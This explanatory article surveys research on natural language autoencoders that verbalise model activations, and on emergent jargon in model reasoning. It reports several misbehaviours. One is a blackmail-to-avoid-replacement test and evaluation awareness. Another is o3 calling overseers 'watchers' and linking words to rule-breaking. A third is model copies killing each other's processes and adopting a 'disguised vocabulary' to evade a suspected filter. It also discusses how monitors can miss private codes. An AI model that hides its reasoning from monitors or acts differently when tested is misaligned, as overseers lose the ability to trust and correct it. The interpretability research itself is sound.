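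A higher FVE only means better reconstruction, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the explanations on five tasks with known answers. One task, for example, checked whether the explanations revealed user traits implied by the text, such as occupation. Results on the tasks improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when Opus 4.6's explanations went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor guide when comparing different models. The researchers point out that a model that read the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these results don't show that the explanations reveal anything beyond the text.

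In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Every test score improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and at mentioning a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information of little use to the reconstructor was replaced by information that helped more.

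One of their results partly answers the objection about the text. They asked Qwen to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book, from either the text or explanations of Qwen's activations. Qwen guessed better from the explanations for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that the activations contain knowledge that Qwen doesn't report when asked. But the verbalizer's warm start used summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and these may have taught the verbalizer what to look for. It would be fairer to compare the verbalizer with a copy of Qwen trained to write the same kind of summary from the text.

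Chalnev's results show that the descriptions leave out much of the information in the activation. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But a simple probe on the activation distinguished positive from negative reviews with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for a model that read the description. After prompts such as "4 * 7 =", a probe could always find the first digit of a two-digit answer, while the descriptions included it only about half the time. They mostly mentioned 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was.

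Much of the reconstruction score seems to come from the last few words of the text. Explanations usually end with a paragraph about the final token, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the others hardly matters. An autoencoder whose warm start used only these final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full version. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it reached 0.64. An FVE in the range reported for Claude may therefore come more from guessing what the model has just read than from describing its thinking.

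### Looking for a private code

The reward allows the verbalizer and reconstructor to develop a private code, and something like this may have happened in early experiments without the warm start. Some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated this as a failure and added the warm start to prevent it. Unfortunately for the question of coined words, they didn't study the garbled text further, and it may have contained strings with stable meanings.

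They tested the later explanations for hidden codes. If an explanation contained hidden information in its exact wording or order, changing these while keeping the meaning should make the reconstruction worse. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

Two other changes reduced the score substantially. One condensed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. Both delete information, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't consider the drop clear evidence of a code. Still, it is odd that contradictory claims help, since they can't all be true. The contradictions might reflect uncertainty between several possibilities, or the reconstructor might use them in a way that a reader would not.

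Paraphrasing also can't reveal a code in the explanation's meaning. If the verbalizer wrote about Korea whenever a text was about Japan, and the reconstructor had learned to reverse this, translating the explanation into French wouldn't hurt the reconstruction. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent swap of this kind.

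A better test is to replace the reconstructor with one that has never trained with the verbalizer. Dingeto (2026) did this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using small models and texts made from templates, such as short stories with a few details filled in. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and its original reconstructor developed a code in which the reconstruction depended on false details. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" for a story about a key, and the reconstructor would use that word to rebuild the activation. For the details that carried codes, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23% with an independent reconstructor. True claims still mattered, so the drop didn't happen just because the independent reconstructor was worse at rebuilding activations.

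Dingeto's experiment shows that private codes can arise easily, but it used template stories, which are much simpler than the text that large models process. Denamganaï tried a similar swap on two publicly released autoencoders, using the reconstructors to pick which of several accounts matched an explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor did no worse than the verbalizer's own. For Gemma-3-12B, the verbalizer's own reconstructor did better in one version of the test, which suggests that the two share some conventions that the outside reconstructor lacks.

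The verbalizer could also make the reconstructor's task too easy by copying the input. Anthropic's explanations sometimes quote the text, but they can't reproduce all of it because they are shorter than the training contexts. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations from the standard design shared an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens with the text. The average rose to 11.2 in a version that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens.

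### Which claims hold up

Even without a code, many claims in the explanations are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that in the Opus 4.6 explanations, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims are usually related to the text's subject. Given a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a real source on Korean history that the text did not mention. Chalnev saw the same pattern in a word problem in which Alice gives away apples, where the description at one token had Sarah giving away marbles.

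Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the explanations of nearby tokens. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes, not individual statements. This is sensible advice, but it limits how precise the explanations can be as names. A term that reliably indicates "something about Korean history" is useful, though much less specific than the sentence it appears in.

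The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructor might be expected to discourage them. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, but these differences were noisy. Writing quality steadily declined, which is less surprising because nothing in the reward favours good writing.

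Directly rewarding accuracy helps, but it can make the explanations vague. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the explanations and added its verdict to the reward. One text announced a Korean-language event at Cornell. The ordinary verbalizer placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while a verbalizer rewarded for accuracy from the start of training described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is correct but too vague to identify the university. Rewarding accuracy only in a short final phase of training reduced false claims with little increase in vagueness.

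All these figures are for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects are harder to verify, and these results give no reason to think they are more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong overall agreement between explanations and sparse autoencoder features, but the explanations are often more specific than the features, so the features can't confirm everything in them.

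### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

To test whether an explanation describes something that affects behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited it and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and its explanation for the activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. Earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5 had found that Haiku represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it starts the second line.

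The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the steering strength relative to the activation's length. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

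The result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors with roughly the right effect. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer had read a plan from the activation. A reconstructor that can represent mice could supply a mouse vector even if the original explanation had been a guess based on the carrot. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text is a more demanding test. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did so consistently in Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier research had located the plan.

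The vector in the rhyme experiment might also just make "mouse" more likely because the edited text contains that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried another edit that didn't mention the desired answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the resulting difference vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector.

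They interpret this as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, propose a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the state influences the choice, but it could as easily be a representation of the instructions as a belief. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

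### A suspicion that nobody can observe

Developers test how models behave in invented situations, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. Some models write this suspicion down, but a model could also have it and not mention it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It chose not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

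Nobody can look up what the model really suspected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead looked for changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. Explaining every token would have been too expensive, so they took 50 random tokens from each transcript of the model's answers. They counted a transcript as showing suspicion if another model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. They tried three manipulations:

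- They compared tests with real use. More than 5% of transcripts showed suspicion on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of these the model never mentioned a test in its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the rate at 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.
- They steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. On all six tests they tried, the rate rose or fell as expected.
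- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results make it likely that the explanations track some state that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this state could represent how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, rather than a belief about being tested. Either would give the same results in the comparison with real use and with the rewritten prompts. The steering experiment is harder to explain by formatting, because its vector came from prompts that said the model was being tested. But the researchers added that vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer read, so the explanations may only have reflected the added vector.

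The rates are also meaningful only in comparison with each other, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress. A rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 26% chance of a test, and the rate depends on the arbitrary choice to sample 50 tokens. If 1% of a transcript's tokens had explanations that mentioned a test, a sample of 50 would include at least one such token about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and a sample of 10 would do so about 10% of the time, with no change in the model.

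The method can also miss suspicion that the model states outright. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it might be in a test in more transcripts than the explanations flagged. This is partly because the tokens to explain are sampled at random, and the remark takes up only a small part of a long answer. But even the explanations of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test. So a higher rate on one test than another is informative, but a low rate doesn't show that the model suspected nothing.

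### What the text may be unable to carry

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable", meaning the model can't express it in language. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to state its trigger even when researchers can detect it in the activations by other means. They are unsure whether a natural language autoencoder would reveal such a trigger.

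An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, but some of that may still be possible to put into words. It may be detail that doesn't fit into a few hundred tokens, or that the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to report. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, explanations kept getting better at naming hidden words and concepts added by steering for most of training.

Researchers could look for missing words directly by adding unused tokens to the verbalizer's vocabulary, exempting them from the penalty and keeping the length limit the same. If the verbalizer started using the tokens and the FVE rose, researchers could write English definitions of them and give the definitions to a separately trained reconstructor. If that reconstructor could then use the tokens too, they would be new words that convey more in a short description than existing English does, rather than a private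 code that only the original reconstructor can use.

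## Why accurate reconstruction does not settle what the words mean

A natural language autoencoder starts out with Claude's vocabulary. Two researchers tested on Qwen2.5-7B whether reconstruction training corrects any bad guesses in the warm start. They changed what Claude wrote and kept the rest of the training the same.

### Training removes useless words but keeps false ones

They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's summaries. After the warm start, the verbalizer included it in every explanation, but reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned Carthage. Explanations can't be longer than 150 tokens, so a remark that doesn't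 help the reconstructor wastes space.

Next, they asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After this warm start, the FVE was only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for ordinary summaries. By the end of training, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.70. But another Claude model still judged 99.3% of the claims in the explanations implausible, meaning untrue of the text. During reinforcement learning, the ordinary autoencoder's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

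The researchers suggest two explanations for how false text can support good reconstruction. One is that a few true words are enough. Even when Claude was supposed to lie, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. The other is that the false claims follow a pattern. If the verbalizer tends to write one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about sport, the reconstructor can learn which kind of text each one indicates. The first explanation fits the finding that the paragraph about the last token matters most for reconstruction, but the second could also be true.

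The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. The explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 are much more accurate, despite a lower FVE (0.61), so the 99.3% figure may not carry over to large models.

### Swapping "dog" and "cat"

Denamganaï's proof that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent swap of meanings takes only one line. Suppose that someone alters a verbalizer V to write "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and alters its reconstructor R to swap the two words back before reading the text. If s is the swap and s⁻¹ the reverse swap, the altered pair turns an activation h into:

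R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The two swaps cancel, so the rebuilt activation and any score computed from it stay the same. But a person who reads that the model is thinking about a cat will be wrong whenever the original explanation correctly said it was thinking about a dog. The same argument applies to any reversible change of wording, including one that exchanges true claims for false ones.

Denamganaï also proves that reading the swapped explanations in ordinary English is equivalent to reading the original ones with the meanings of the two words swapped. What a reader learns therefore depends on whether the reader and the autoencoder use words the same way, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure.

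The argument draws on the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games. In these games, a speaker sees something that a listener can't see and sends a signal, and both players win if the listener responds suitably. A speaker might hang out a red flag for rain and a blue flag for sun, so that the listener knows whether to take an umbrella. The opposite code would work just as well. For Lewis, a signal's meaning is just the convention the players have settled on. In an autoencoder, the verbalizer is the speaker, the reconstructor is the listener, and a person who reads the explanations is an outsider who had no part in settling the convention.

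The choice of words still has some effect in actual training, however. Swapping "dog" and "cat" would increase the penalty for moving away from the language of the warm start. This helps keep the words close to their English meanings if the warm start used them correctly, but after a false warm start the penalty favours falsehoods. Denamganaï also points out that the proof doesn't rule out a correlation between good reconstruction and readable explanations in the autoencoders that people actually train. Experiments are needed to find out whether there is one.

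### The right conversation but the wrong details

Denamganaï tested the autoencoders that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on 96 and 93 real chatbot conversations, respectively. A language model wrote short, true descriptions of aspects of each conversation, such as its topic or the user's request. It then made up to eight false versions of each description by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A reader had to pick out the true description using only the explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation.

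Readers can sometimes spot an edited account without using the explanation, so Denamganaï also gave each reader an explanation from a different conversation as a baseline. A language model ranked the true account above 61.5% of the alternatives when given the right explanations for Qwen, and above 56.3% when given the wrong ones. The gain is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the right explanations achieved: (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%.

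When the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, the task was much easier. For Qwen, the gains were 58% to 74% for nearly all the readers that used the explanation or the activation. The explanations therefore usually contain enough to identify the conversation. They did much worse at separating a true account from a nearly true one, as these gains for Qwen show:

| Reader | True account in its original wording | True account paraphrased |
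|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the explanation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The autoencoder's own reconstructor, comparing each account with the explanation | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

For Gemma, the language model gained about 25% from the explanations. For Qwen, the reconstructor's gain almost disappeared when the true account was reworded, so the reconstructor had mostly been matching the wording.

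The poor results may not come from a flaw in the verbalizer. A single activation may not contain every detail of a conversation, and the probe, which read the activation directly, did little better. The scores from the conversation are also near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only rivals that another model could reject by reading it. Still, a good name for a state should exclude similar states as well as dissimilar ones, and reconstruction training never requires the verbalizer to distinguish a true description from a nearly true one.

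A possible private convention in Gemma's autoencoder can't explain these results either, since Qwen's autoencoder showed no signs of one and did no better. The evidence that Gemma's has such a convention is also mixed. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's when the accounts had their original wording, but 18 points less when they were paraphrased, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal.

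### A hint that the explanations never mention

Anyone could answer all of these questions by reading the conversation, without an autoencoder. Denamganaï's second test was about whether a hint caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation alone.

In one example, Qwen answered B to a multiple-choice question. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor had indicated D, Qwen switched to D, so the hint had caused the answer. In a control prompt, the professor indicated B and Qwen answered B again. Qwen's answer matches the hint in both conversations, so only the run without a hint shows which answer the hint caused.

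The activation just before the answer contained some information about whether a hint had driven that answer. On two sets of questions, a linear probe ranked a hint-driven answer above a control 73% and 72% of the time in Qwen, and 87% and 76% of the time in Gemma. Chance is 50% in each case. A hint that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, so the probe might have detected wrong answers instead. But it reached 84% on questions from one set where Qwen's own answer was wrong too.

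Readers of the explanations gained at most 8%, and none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The comparison favours the probe because Denamganaï trained it on this question, while the verbalizer had to write a general description. The explanations also covered only one token position, and explanations for other positions might have mentioned the hint. Still, the result shows that a probe can read a state from an activation whose explanation does not mention it, even when plain English words for that state exist.

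### Picking out a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld make a similar distinction within a single sentence. They imagine an explanation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part describes what the state does. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation. An experiment that altered the state could distinguish between these two accounts of what it does, because they predict different behaviour.

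Three ideas from philosophy help explain why accurate reconstruction doesn't settle what a description means. Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from the way it presents it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Saul Kripke argued that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving its meaning. "The length of a certain stick in Paris", for example, once fixed which length "metre" referred to. Robert Nozick called a belief sensitive if a person wouldn't hold it if it were false. The belief that a description is true isn't sensitive if it rests on a high reconstruction score, because a false description could have scored just as well.

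Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the example is idealised. The Carthage experiment suggests that training tends to remove text that contributes nothing, so a clause about what a state does may survive because it helps the reconstructor. But their argument applies even if the clause helps, because a clause raises the score by moving the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and a false clause can do that too.

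Kripke's point that a name doesn't have to describe what it names also applies to coined words. "Echoflux" could be a good name for a state if a model used it for that state and no other. Good reconstruction could be some evidence that it does, although Denamganaï's results are a reason to check similar states separately. The model's definition of "echoflux" would be a further claim, and reconstruction wouldn't show whether it was true.

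Anthropic's researchers recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and checking them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that for hidden goals or deception in a real model, there is often no other record to check against. They propose three conditions for accepting an explanation:

- Someone must test it in a way that could prove it wrong, such as by changing the state and observing the model.
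- A report should keep the words that identify a state apart from the words that say what it does.
- The more harm a wrong explanation could do, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

They also suggest an easy first check, using the method that changed "rabbit" to "mouse". A researcher could edit the clause about the state's purpose and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, the researcher can steer with the difference between the two reconstructions to test what the clause predicts.

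### Training the model to be easier to describe

Dingeto tested claims in explanations from the released Qwen autoencoder by making them false one at a time. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims mattered to the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a related check, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing whole explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the text.

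Two obvious fixes failed. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that mattered to the reconstruction led it to rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the reward, but its claims did no better on a separate check. Training the target model to make its activations more like their reconstructions removed information from the activations.

Dingeto's own method, RECAP, also trains the target model, but towards facts chosen in advance. While the model learns to predict text, small linear readers attached to one of its layers learn to recover those facts from its activations:

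total loss = prediction loss + w · (error in recovering the chosen facts)

The constant w sets how much the second part counts. Because the training adjusts the whole model, it learns to keep the chosen facts easy to read. Autoencoders had previously developed private codes in template stories. With this training, new autoencoders stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

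The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, where the chosen facts were whether certain words had occurred recently. With RECAP, 44% to 46% of the words the verbalizer reported had really occurred, compared with 6% without it. The model's ability to predict text did not clearly decline with 64 chosen words, but it did with 512. A separately trained probe recovered the words much more reliably than the verbalizer. The probe could also check the verbalizer's claims, even when an adversary had edited an explanation to contain a lie and still get a high reconstruction score.

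Adding RECAP to a finished model requires more training, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of later fine-tuning unless RECAP training continues. Its success shows only that the model stores a fact, and Dingeto found that altering the stored information hardly changed the model's behaviour. The biggest limitation for coined words is that someone has to choose the facts in advance, so RECAP can make a model's states easier to describe in existing terms but can't find a concept that nobody has thought of.

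### More useful and less accurate

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) partly defend the original training and offer a fix for it. They tracked new autoencoders for three open models during training and measured usefulness separately from accuracy.

To measure usefulness, they gave a language model an explanation and a question about the original text. For "Alice lent Bob a book", they might ask who lent the book and compare the correct explanation with one for "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation that mentions only that someone lent a book doesn't help. After the warm start, the right answer was roughly two to three times as probable with the correct explanation as with the other one. A few hundred training steps later, it was about three to eleven times as probable. Reconstruction training therefore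 adds some detail that distinguishes similar texts. Denamganaï's accounts covered whole conversations, which may be why they showed so little of that detail.

Meanwhile, the text contradicted or didn't support a growing share of claims, and the writing got worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a steady rate of false claims, so the trend may depend on the model or on how researchers judge claims. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, the text contradicted or didn't support 76% to 93% of claims. Some unsupported claims may be true, so the share of false claims may be lower.

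Lek and colleagues partly blame the score, because it can fail to reflect real information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation is "horizontal". This rules out two of the four possibilities, but a reconstructor that must return a single vector of length 1 still has an average squared error of 2, the same as without the explanation. For example, if it returns (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half.

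Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added and asks it to remove the noise with the help of the explanation. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "horizontal" now settles which one it was, and the verbalizer gets credit for the word. The share of contradicted or unsupported claims was lower than with ordinary training for all three models:

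| Model | Claims contradicted or unsupported, ordinary training | With Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly, ordinary training | With Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

This is progress, but most claims still lack support. Denamganaï's argument also applies to the new reward, because a reconstructor that removes noise could swap "dog" and "cat" back just as easily. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may still favour unsupported wording. All their accuracy figures come from a language model acting as judge.

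### Secret words

The best evidence that a verbalizer's words can have their ordinary meanings comes from tests with a known answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* fine-tuned four models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it, then applied Anthropic's released verbalizers, which had never been trained on the fine-tuned models. The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

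Part of that success could come from the text, since a model that hints at the moon may write about tides or the night sky. But the text can't explain all of it. The user's messages and the formatting around them were identical for all three secret words and contained none of them, yet the explanations included the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of these positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

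In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested 20 secret words in each of the same four models. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original version on the same text, subtracted one activation from the other and gave the verbalizer the difference. For most of the fine-tuned models, the verbalizer named the secret word at some position.

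They say that their prompts never mention the secret words, but one of the 20 prompts asks for a story about a robot who learns to dance, and "dance" is a secret word. This probably matters little, since subtracting the original model's activation should remove most of what both models take from the prompt. More importantly, the verbalizer produced secret words most often at tokens before the user's message, where the text was only formatting and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." The user's message can't affect activations at earlier tokens.

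The verbalizer sometimes names a word whether or not it is the secret. "Book", and to a lesser extent "song", came up often for models with other secrets, so finding either one was weak evidence that it was the secret. The researchers also knew which word to look for and counted a success if any of four explanations contained it. Someone who didn't know the word would have to pick it out from everything else in the explanations. Comparing several fine-tuned models, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend, would make that easier.

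In another test, the verbalizers received the results of arithmetic on word activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The explanations named the expected answer 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. A verbalizer that had swapped the meanings of its nouns would fail this test whatever its reconstruction score.

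Training can make verbalizers better at naming secrets. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained two of the verbalizers on six secret words, with an extra reward for naming the right one, and tested them on seven others. Qwen's verbalizer went from naming the right word 9.2% of the time to 35.8%, and it rarely named the wrong secret. Gemma-3-12B's improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

The verbalizers did less well when the right answer was not a single word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried the Qwen verbalizer on three models that others had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. Such fine-tuning can make a model behave badly more generally. An AI agent used the explanations to work out what had changed, and its conclusions scored an average of 2.7 out of 5. That was better than questioning the models without looking inside them (1.8), but worse than using an Activation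 Oracle (3.2) or an older method that also compares activations (3.6). The explanations usually opened with a label for the format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing, so the agent tended to miss the misbehaviour.

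## Jargon that appears during training without being requested

In the methods described so far, someone trains a word into a model or asks for a description. Models also develop unusual vocabulary without being asked, mostly in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes any text that led to correct results more likely, whether or not a person could follow it.

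### A card puzzle in shorthand

One of the clearest examples comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training and found that, in a few kinds of task, long stretches of reasoning filled with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The model usually returned to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

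The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model would start in ordinary language and become incomprehensible in most of its long attempts. Anthropic prints an excerpt without explaining the terms, but the puzzle resembles FreeCell, a solitaire game with a few spare cells that each hold one card. Anyone who knows that game can work out much of the jargon:

| Term | Probable meaning |
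|---|---|
| t1, t2, … t8 | the columns of cards |
| dig | take cards off a column to reach one underneath |
| celled | placed in a spare cell |
| seat | a place where a card can go |
| drains | leaves its cell for a seat |
| window | the period during which a card occupies a cell |
| chunk-cap | how many cards can move together |
| 💀 | this plan fails |

The notation is also consistent. The model writes "{6♠}+2" when one card is in a cell, "+1" when there are two, and "FULL" when there are three, so the puzzle must have three cells. In FreeCell, a player can normally move one more card at a time than there are empty cells, which fits the excerpt's "chunk-cap" of 1 when the cells are full. When the model finds that four cards would need cells at once, it adds four skulls.

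The closest thing to a coined name is "THE TRIANGLE", which stands for the nine of hearts, the four of clubs and the eight of hearts. The six of spades already occupies one cell, and these three cards all need the two remaining cells. The model has named a deadlock in this particular game, as a chess player might name a recurring problem in a position.

One excerpt can't show how much of the jargon makes sense, and Anthropic chose this one because it was extreme. In Anthropic's broader tests, the model's reasoning was clearly harder to read than that of three earlier Claude models. But on maths and physics questions with known solutions, another model could find the solution method in its reasoning about as often as in that of other recent Claude models. The most extreme jargon therefore seems limited to a few long tasks.

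The return to normal language is also incomplete, since early users found some of what the model wrote to them dense and hard to follow. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, doesn't mention jargon, but that isn't evidence that it went away.

In one incident, several copies of the model working on maths problems were accidentally given the same folder and began shutting down each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was reacting to keywords in their reasoning, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". A reader could not recover the content of such words from their usual meanings.

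### "Watchers" and "marinade"

In 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied reasoning from OpenAI's model o3, which has a different set of odd words. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" were far more common in this reasoning than in ordinary web text. Some of the odd words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to be associated with breaking rules. Others, including "illusions" and "overshadow", changed meaning from one use to the next and often appeared in cryptic phrases like "disclaim illusions".

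In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI described how some of these meanings had developed. They compared versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, on five tests, each set in an invented situation. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common, and they increasingly referred to something outside the story, such as whoever might be monitoring or scoring the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, because each is an ordinary word that looks harmless in a single sentence.

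Reading such a word in its usual sense can lead to mistakes. METR, which evaluates models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed a test to the wrong organisation, such as the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI suggests this may not be a factual error. In the five tests, the model used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and it applied the word to almost anything related to deception, evaluation or AI safety.

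*The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay, points out that two of o3's odd words, "marinade" and "illusions", also appear in published reasoning from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, perhaps because all three models share a base model. If so, models may inherit these words whether or not the words still help them.

### Why training might produce such words

One explanation is that jargon is useful. A long card game involves many similar facts, and "9♥-window" is shorter than a sentence about when the nine of hearts occupies a cell. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) deliberately gave models new vocabulary items for phrases that recur in their reasoning. Many of these phrases mark familiar moves, such as checking a step or changing strategy. The text became somewhat shorter and remained readable, which shows that reasoning has room for abbreviation.

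Word choice can also affect how well a model reasons. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) renamed the actions in a block-stacking puzzle and gave it to QwQ-32B, whose accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the names. It did worst with names that already had related meanings, such as "plant" and "harvest", probably because those meanings interfered. A model might therefore benefit from a term with no misleading associations, although people supplied the names in this experiment.

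The words could also be a leftover habit. If "marinade" happened to appear in several successful attempts early in training, reinforcement learning would make it more likely, along with everything else in those attempts, even if it contributed nothing. Or the words could be noise that training never removed because it didn't reduce reward.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts no limit on how far a model's language can move from human language. The reward depends only on the answer, so the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answers at least as good. Training a model to imitate worked solutions does set a limit, because the model has to keep giving those solutions a reasonable probability.

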